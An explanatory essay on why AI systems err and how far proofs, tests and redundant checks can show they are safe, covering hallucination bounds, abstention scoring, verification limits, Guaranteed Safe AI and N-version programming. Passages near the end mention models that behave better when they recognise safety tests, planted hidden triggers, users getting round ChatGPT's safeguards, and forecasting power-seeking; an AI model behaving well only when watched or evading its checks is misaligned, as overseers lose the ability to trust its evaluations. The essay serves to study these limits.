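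Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once, which gives a good estimate of how often the next item will be new, so about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people missing from the training set. A model that imitates the text well will also make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each of them.

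Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If s is the share of the N training statements that are about someone who appears only once, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, with δ = 0, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. The original version subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82%, so it would have guaranteed nothing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, their bound also weakens as the training set grows, until it guarantees nothing.

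The argument does not cover facts that appear many times or that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a model had invented. They think invented references like these must have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity, because references to published articles tend to appear in many places. They also warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because developers train models further after the models learn to imitate text.

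In the birthday example, the model gives each of the 365 dates roughly the same low probability, which accurately reflects that it lacks the information to answer. The reader doesn't see this uncertainty because the program picks one date and writes it in an ordinary sentence. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detect hallucinations from a model's own probabilities, its internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions. A hallucination can therefore be a blind spot for the reader even when the model contains the information needed to avoid it.

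### Declining to answer, and errors nobody meets

Kalai and colleagues reply to Xu and colleagues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been trained to imitate text. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is a very limited assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which models that go beyond their training data either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. Their counterexample refutes the claim that every model must hallucinate, but it doesn't show how much a model has to give up to avoid hallucinating.

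Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof and strengthen it. They show that every model errs infinitely often on a single truth that no program can compute. But infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but they make up only about one in a million of those people ask.

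Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training examples, drawn from the same source as the questions people will ask, the probability of error can be as small as anyone likes. The proof uses a program that memorises every short question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. The amount of data required is impractical. For questions of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space, the guarantee requires more examples than there are possible strings, about 4 × 10²⁸. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the program. They use it to argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. The program also never misleads anyone, because all its errors are blanks, though they don't dwell on this.

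| Argument | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The truth may be whatever defeats the model, and declining counts as an error | Every model errs somewhere |
| Kalai and Vempala | The model imitates its training text, including facts with no pattern | It errs about as often as facts appear only once |
| Kalai and colleagues | The model may decline, and need not imitate text | A model can avoid all hallucinations |
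| Suzuki and colleagues | People's questions resemble plentiful, correct training data | Errors remain but can be extremely rare |

These results don't contradict each other. For a deployed model, the third and fourth assumptions matter most, and both are only partly true. Models can decline to answer but often don't, and people ask questions that don't resemble the training data.

### When a guess is worth making

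Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and declining scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. That is more than 0 only if

p > k/(k + 1)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. If there is no penalty, any guess is worth making.

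Most tests of language models use the last of these rules. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess. To see how much the scoring matters, suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 20.

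| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if mistakes are free | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Declines the hard 20 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76 | 64 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the threshold and the matching penalty to the instructions of existing tests. A test could then check whether a model declines to answer when it should, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

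To decline at the right moments, a model must be calibrated and must also give hard questions lower confidence than easy ones. If the model in the example reported 80% confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 80 of the 100 right when it answers them all. But because 80% is above the 75% threshold, it would answer everything and score 20. Further training can also make calibration worse. Charts that OpenAI published for its model GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to imitate text, and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

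### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge that models must answer from memory. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and omits ones that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. The model in the table above would have a rate of 100% if it answered everything (20 out of 20), and 17% if it declined the hard questions (4 out of 24).

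By early December 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had found was 4%, for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort got the most questions right, 79%, and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21), meaning that when it didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer.

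A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about one question in eight. A model that got only 20% right and had a hallucination rate of 15% would also give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it would be far less useful.

A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only about a billion parameters.

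Developers can change this behaviour quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from one version of Gemini to the next. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test first appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The incentives have begun to change too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company's overall ranking now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. With those weights, the model in the example would score higher by declining the hard questions.

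Training a model to decline usually makes it give fewer right answers too, because some of its guesses would have been correct. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for any response that was either correct or openly uncertain. Before training, the model rarely declined questions from PopQA, a factual question set, and gave more than three wrong answers for every right one. After training, it declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This is a large improvement, but the model still gave more wrong answers (about 27 per 100 questions) than right ones (about 18). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can adjust the trade-off by changing the reward for declining, and that moderate rewards reduce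 wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Mistakes in one's own text

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it has the knowledge to recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same wrong answer or faulty step either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the sum, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it stopped writing without correcting it.

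Tsui measures the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's text)

Self-Correction Bench compares how often models correct a mistake placed in their own output with how often they correct the same mistake in a user's message. If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 28% when it was in its own output, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that answer directly, without first writing out their reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With one version of Qwen3-14B, it raised average accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8%.

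Tsui traces the problem to training data. The examples that teach models to answer users are mostly polished and hardly ever show a writer noticing a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models that write out their reasoning, as many of the strongest now do, had little or no blind spot of this kind, and some did slightly better with mistakes in their own text.

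The 64.5% figure does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the mistakes into the models' replies. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made, presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The experiment also can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears, since a model tends to reply after a user's message and stop after a finished answer.

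Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in people. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, and named this the "bias blind spot". In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of that bias, and most still said their ratings were fair. Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in their own conscious thoughts, where it leaves little trace, but judge others by their behaviour.

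Tsui calls the resemblance superficial, and it does have an important limit. One word is often enough to make a model check its work, but telling people about a bias does little to convince them that they have it. Still, both models and people can spot the fault when the mistake is someone else's.

### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration is measured across many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still have a blind spot. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Fifty of the 100 mistakes could come from one unusual kind of question that the model got wrong every time. The model would still be perfectly calibrated at that level of confidence, and a rule to answer only when confidence is above 85% would let all 50 of those mistakes through.

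A model is most likely to be confidently wrong on unusual questions, because it learns how confident to be from the same examples that teach it what to answer. For the program that told cats from dogs by colour, colour gave the right answer in every training picture, so nothing in its training lowered its confidence on a white dog. The same problem affected the networks that classified what looked like noise as a cat with more than 90% confidence, and the Go network that was confidently wrong about who would own the points around a ring.

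Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as one of several causes of hallucination, and give an example that does not involve ignorance of facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3 every time, and two other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. A related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues think the model's weakness at this task matters more than how rare the question is. Either way, the instruction did not help, because the model did not treat the question as one it might get wrong.

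A designer can add a second program that detects unfamiliar inputs and makes the model decline them. This works well for inputs that would look strange to a person, such as random noise. A white dog is harder to detect if the training pictures include many dogs and many white objects but no white dogs. A detector that rejected every new combination would make a language model decline many questions it would have answered correctly, because almost every long question combines familiar words in a new way.

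## Whether proof or testing can show that no failures remain

A model that doesn't detect its own mistakes could still be safe to use if its developers showed beforehand that it makes no serious ones. They could try to prove this from its code, or run it many times and count its failures. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody would think to test. But no single method can find the right proof for every program.

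### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice established this limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose answer depends on what a program does when it runs, and is yes for some programs and no for others. No program can answer any such question correctly for all programs. The theorem applies to "Will this program ever delete a file?" but not to "Does the code contain the word 'delete'?", which a checker can answer by reading the text.

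*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem with a version of the diagonal construction. In this version, an AI system contains a copy of a safety checker and runs it on the system's own code. The system does something harmful if the checker labels it "safe" and behaves perfectly if the label is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way.

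*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same theory to a machine far more intelligent than people. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T that does no harm by itself, one can write a new program that runs T and then harms people. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm detector could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

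Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible, because blocking a superintelligence exactly when it would do harm requires a perfect harm detector. They accept that an approximate detector could have an arbitrarily small error rate, but not zero. In an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they pointed out that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They added that computability theory cannot settle whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence.

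Like the existence claim, Rice's theorem implies that each checker fails on some program, though another checker may judge that program correctly. A checker that is also allowed to answer "not proved" can avoid mistakes, but it will reject some safe programs, which may be acceptable if the alternative is approving a dangerous one.

### One program instead of every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

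Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, so a guarantee about it would require a guarantee about every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either. Even a system that can run any program may be predictable in the respects that matter. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a page contains but can block all of it from accessing the user's files. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

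The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with 10 bits of memory and no outside input has only 1,024 states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore learn its entire behaviour by watching 1,024 steps. But a machine with 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states, far too many to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accordingly separates what is impossible in principle from what takes too much computation. A fixed, finite system can always be checked in principle, but in the worst case this takes an impractical amount of computation.

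Melo and colleagues conclude from this that developers should start with parts proved to have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of training an arbitrary system and then asking whether it is aligned. For instance, a single layer of a neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so a network with a hundred such layers always finishes too. People can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

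Melo and colleagues also describe a system with a built-in judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but the judge itself can be wrong, and they say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Filters also have worst-case limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

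The guarantee can also fail when a model runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent. A judge that approves any bank transfer below £1,000 would approve a thousand transfers of £999 in a row. If the loop never ends, there may be no final result to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

They argue that once a system is certain to stop, its alignment and other properties become decidable, meaning that a program can in principle determine them. This is true only if the input size is also limited. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program for n steps, and misbehave only if the other program has stopped by then. It always finishes, but no general method can tell whether some n will make it misbehave. If inputs were limited to 20 bits, a checker could try all of them, about two million. Language models also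 have a limit on input length, but it is much too large for anyone to try every input.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2023 survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, collects many more limits of this kind. Melo and colleagues describe these results, like their own, as limits on what anyone can determine about an arbitrary AI system. Some of the proofs may no longer work if the designers get to choose the system, so each is worth checking.

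### Certificates for neural networks

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no checker of AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete checker approves every aligned one, and a tractable checker finishes in time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the system. A checker can have any two of these properties.

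| Property given up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A solver that rules out every possible violation | May take exponentially long |
| Completeness | A quick calculation of limits on the output | Some aligned systems get no certificate |
| Soundness | A pass mark on a set of tests | Some misaligned systems pass |

For neural networks, the argument rests on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If the set of units passing on their input is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.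 Agarwal accepts that this limit, not undecidability, applies to today's language models. Undecidability would require unlimited memory, and these models have a fixed maximum input length and limited numerical precision.

Agarwal's other theorem is about evidence. In the main example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot tell them apart. A sound checker, meaning one that never approves a misaligned system, would have to reject both if it relied on these tests. Agarwal infers that more computing power would not help.

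This holds for a checker that sees only the system's outputs. A checker that can read the threshold needs only to compare it with 0.05. Developers can read all the weights of their own models, although a large network's weights are much harder to interpret than one threshold. The conclusion still holds, because the NP-completeness result implies that no checker has all three properties unless P = NP.

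Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of input values. Interval bound propagation, a method that calculates limits on a network's output, proved this minimum for regions covering up to 49% of the square, but not for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

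The method gives loose limits because it doesn't track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately only shows that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Cutting the range into ten equal pieces and checking each one narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. Agarwal's network was also small enough for an exact check. Each of its 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, each with its own linear formula. The experiment therefore shows only the weakness of one fast method. The network also may not have had the property everywhere, since it got only 95% of the test points right. In that case, it was correct not to certify the whole square.

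### A proof that goes too far

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that every useful universal approximator is full of "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in the input greatly changes the output. A universal approximator is a type of network that, with enough units, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. By Yao's calculation, almost every possible input to a model the size of GPT-4 is a potential failure.

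Yao's argument starts from the fact that common networks divide their inputs into a huge number of regions, with a different linear formula in each. Yao then wrongly treats the boundaries between regions as catastrophes. The formulas on either side of a boundary agree where they meet, so the output doesn't jump there. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones, moving its input from −0.001 to 0.001 only changes its output from 0 to 0.001.

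Yao also cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney as proof that almost every smooth function is dense with catastrophes, but Whitney showed nearly the opposite. The unusual points of a typical smooth function are of a few simple kinds and take up almost no space, just as the only perfectly level points in a typical landscape are its summits, passes and hollows. Yao then argues that a universal approximator must contain catastrophes because it can approximate functions that have them. This confuses a type of network with a particular network, since the same type can also approximate functions that have none.

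The paper's central formula contradicts basic facts about networks. It puts an upper limit on the share of inputs at which the network is stable, and this limit shrinks as the changes to the input become smaller. The limit should grow instead, since a network that can withstand a large change can also withstand a small one. On a bounded range of inputs, standard networks are uniformly continuous, so for any tolerated change in output, some size of input change is small enough to stay within that tolerance at every input. Every input is then stable, but Yao's formula puts the stable share close to zero. In another calculation, Yao finds that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, so even a single-unit network would be unsafe.

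Adversarial examples are real evidence, because a classifier's label can jump even when its scores change smoothly. But they don't show that every useful system must have such jumps, and the few lines of code that play Nim perfectly are a counterexample. Yao concedes that a random input in practice is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because real data occupy a small part of the input space. The claimed density over all possible inputs would therefore be a poor guide to the risk in use, even if it were correct.

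Other researchers had already established the parts of the argument that hold: large networks have too many regions to test one by one, exact checking is hard in the worst case, and attackers can often find errors that random tests miss. Yao's further claims, for instance that any system able to interpret a network must itself be uninterpretable, depend on the main theorem and fail with it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

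*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI needs safety guarantees based on theory, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the forces involved. The paper proposes equipping an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

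For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. The specification is that the robot must never hit a person who is standing still. A verifier can prove that the robot meets this specification by braking whenever someone is 1.2 metres ahead. But if water on the floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and will hit the person, even though the proof contains no mistake. The error is in the world model, and the verifier cannot detect it.

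The designers could use a more cautious world model, in which the braking force may be as low as a quarter of its normal value. The robot would then have to start braking 4 metres away, which is safer but slower. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where feasible. They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. That is manageable for a warehouse robot but much harder for an assistant that talks to millions of people. No one has a complete mathematical definition of harm to use as the specification, either.

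*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises proposals of this kind. A commenter finds some of the criticism reasonable when applied to bolder claims by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, but objects that the post doesn't address what Dalrymple and colleagues specifically propose. Their proposal does require less than certainty, since it allows several world models at once and accepts a limit on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof.

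Researchers can also deal with an imperfect world model by measuring how wrong it is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse and whose error researchers can measure. Suppose that at each step, the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most 0.1 percentage points in total. Over 100 steps, the errors add up to at most 10 points, so a proved failure probability of 0.1% becomes a guarantee of at most 10.1% in the real world. This guarantee accounts for the model's error, but it is weak and still depends on the environment staying like the one where researchers measured that error.

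Formal proof has worked best for ordinary software with a clear specification. Examples include an operating system proved to do what its designers intended (CSER) and train scheduling (Alfonseca and colleagues). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme showed about a decade ago that formal proofs could make software meaningfully secure. For neural networks, Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderately sized components such as embedded controllers, but nobody has proved that a large language model is safe in general.

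Dalrymple launched the largest test of the proposal, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled plans to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for this, because general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

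Nora Ammann, the programme's director since 2026, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis. The £18 million intended for training now goes to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and invited teams either to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it.

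The change of plan doesn't show that proofs fail. AI systems now find computer-checked proofs of very hard theorems, and a small, simple program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the AI system that wrote it. Proving things about software should become much easier. But as Ammann observes, trust then depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still need to examine carefully. Her programme also plans to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the world model. The robot's designers could do this by measuring how quickly it slows down. They would discover the wet floor the first time the robot braked on it, though someone might already be in the way.

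### A million tests without a failure

Testing needs no world model, because the system runs in the real world or something close to it. Its weakness is that the absence of failures is limited evidence. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and the tests are a random sample of those uses. The probability of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests with no failures, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

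A system that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail up to 3 times per million uses. If people use it a billion times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

The rule also shows why to be cautious about claims based on fewer tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that travels a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of travelling that far without a failure, so "probably" is about as much as the evidence supports. For 95% confidence, the car would need to travel three million miles without a failure.

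### Failures that have not happened yet

Tests usually do find some failures, and their pattern provides information about those still missing. Suppose testers read 10,000 conversations with a model and sort the failures into types. They find 12 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which also appeared in the argument about birthdays, puts the probability that the next conversation will show a new type of failure at about

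12/10,000 = 0.12%

The reason is easy to see if one imagines setting aside one of the 10,000 conversations at random. It shows a type of failure missing from all the others only if it contains one of the 12 that occurred once, which has a probability of 12 in 10,000. The next conversation should be in much the same position. (This assumes that no conversation contains more than one of them.)

So if the model has a thousand more conversations, the testers should expect about one to reveal a new type of failure. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 observations, and it depends on how finely the testers divide failures into types. It doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be. It also counts only failures that the testers recognise, so it misses any mistake they share with the model. If every type had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though undiscovered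 types could remain.

Erik Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting a particular unwanted behaviour that developers have never seen in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model will show the behaviour in its response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher, and the highest rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. The researchers fit a curve to the highest probabilities and extend it to the number of questions that the model will receive in use.

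For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻¹² of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if it does so again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of a million questions will have a probability of about 10^(−3.8), or 1 in 6,000. Anyone who asked that question repeatedly would probably see the behaviour within several thousand attempts, although a test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly not have revealed it.

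Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when unwanted behaviours would emerge across up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. This improves on the rule of three, which uses only the number of failures and not how close the model came to failing. But developers have to name the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot find a type of failure nobody has thought of.

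### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the questions in testing resemble the questions in use. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 questions about an uncommon medical condition. If such questions make up one in 10,000 of the tests, a million tests include only 100 of them, and the model has a 90% chance of answering them all correctly. A hospital network then adopts the model, and such questions rise to one in ten of its uses. At a billion uses a day, the model now makes 100,000 mistakes a day on these questions, although the rule of three seemed to limit its mistakes to 3,000.

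A system can itself change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them, so a safety record from the early years may not last. They expect powerful AI to create many situations that have never occurred before. An attacker can change a system's inputs much faster. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, a model can contain a planted trigger that is practically impossible to find without already knowing what it is.

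Tests also lose much of their value if the model can recognise them. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how people evaluate AI systems. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them, then only 10,000 of a million tests reveal how it behaves in use. If none of those shows a failure, the rule of three still allows up to 3 failures per 10,000 uses, or 300,000 a day at a billion uses a day. Developers wouldn't know how few of the tests were informative unless they could measure how often the model recognised one. Adding more tests of the same kind would help only slowly, so making the tests harder to distinguish from real use would be better.

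Other industries rarely rely on testing alone. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. Engineers record these decisions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI because it begins only when the model is finished and argues mainly that nobody has found a problem. They want developers to start the argument before training and keep revising it while the system is in use. Engineers call a safety case "paper safety" if it merely confirms a decision someone has already made. A good safety case states its assumptions, such as how fast a robot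 can brake or what people will ask a model, so that someone can check whether they still hold.

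## Covering one system's blind spots with another

Developers who can neither prove a system safe nor test it for long enough can add other systems to catch its mistakes. One mind can sometimes know what another cannot know about itself. If different minds have different blind spots, a group might cover every member's blind spots.

Suppose three checks each miss 1% of a model's serious errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one error in a million (0.01³). Now suppose that one error in a thousand is of a kind that all three checks miss. Each check can still miss 1% overall, but together they now miss about one error in a thousand. Improving the checks on every other kind of error, or adding a fourth check with the same gap, would barely lower that rate.

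Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If π is the share of cases on which all m members of a group fail for a common reason, and α₀ is the chance that a member fails on any other case, the share on which they all fail is

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

As the group grows, β falls towards π but never below it. In the example, the correlation between two checks' misses is only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. So a correlation that looks weak can make three checks a thousand times less reliable than the simple calculation implies.

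The arithmetic also holds only if any one check can block an output. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs, three independent checks together reject about 3% of them. A majority vote rejects far fewer, but lets an error through whenever at least two of the three checks miss it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The worry about shared misses comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the versions run side by side and vote on each output. By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in the Airbus A310's wing controls and in Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Most analyses of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

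In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

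Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may make matters worse, because it catches the unusual mistakes of individual programmers and leaves the ones that many people make.

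Some supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

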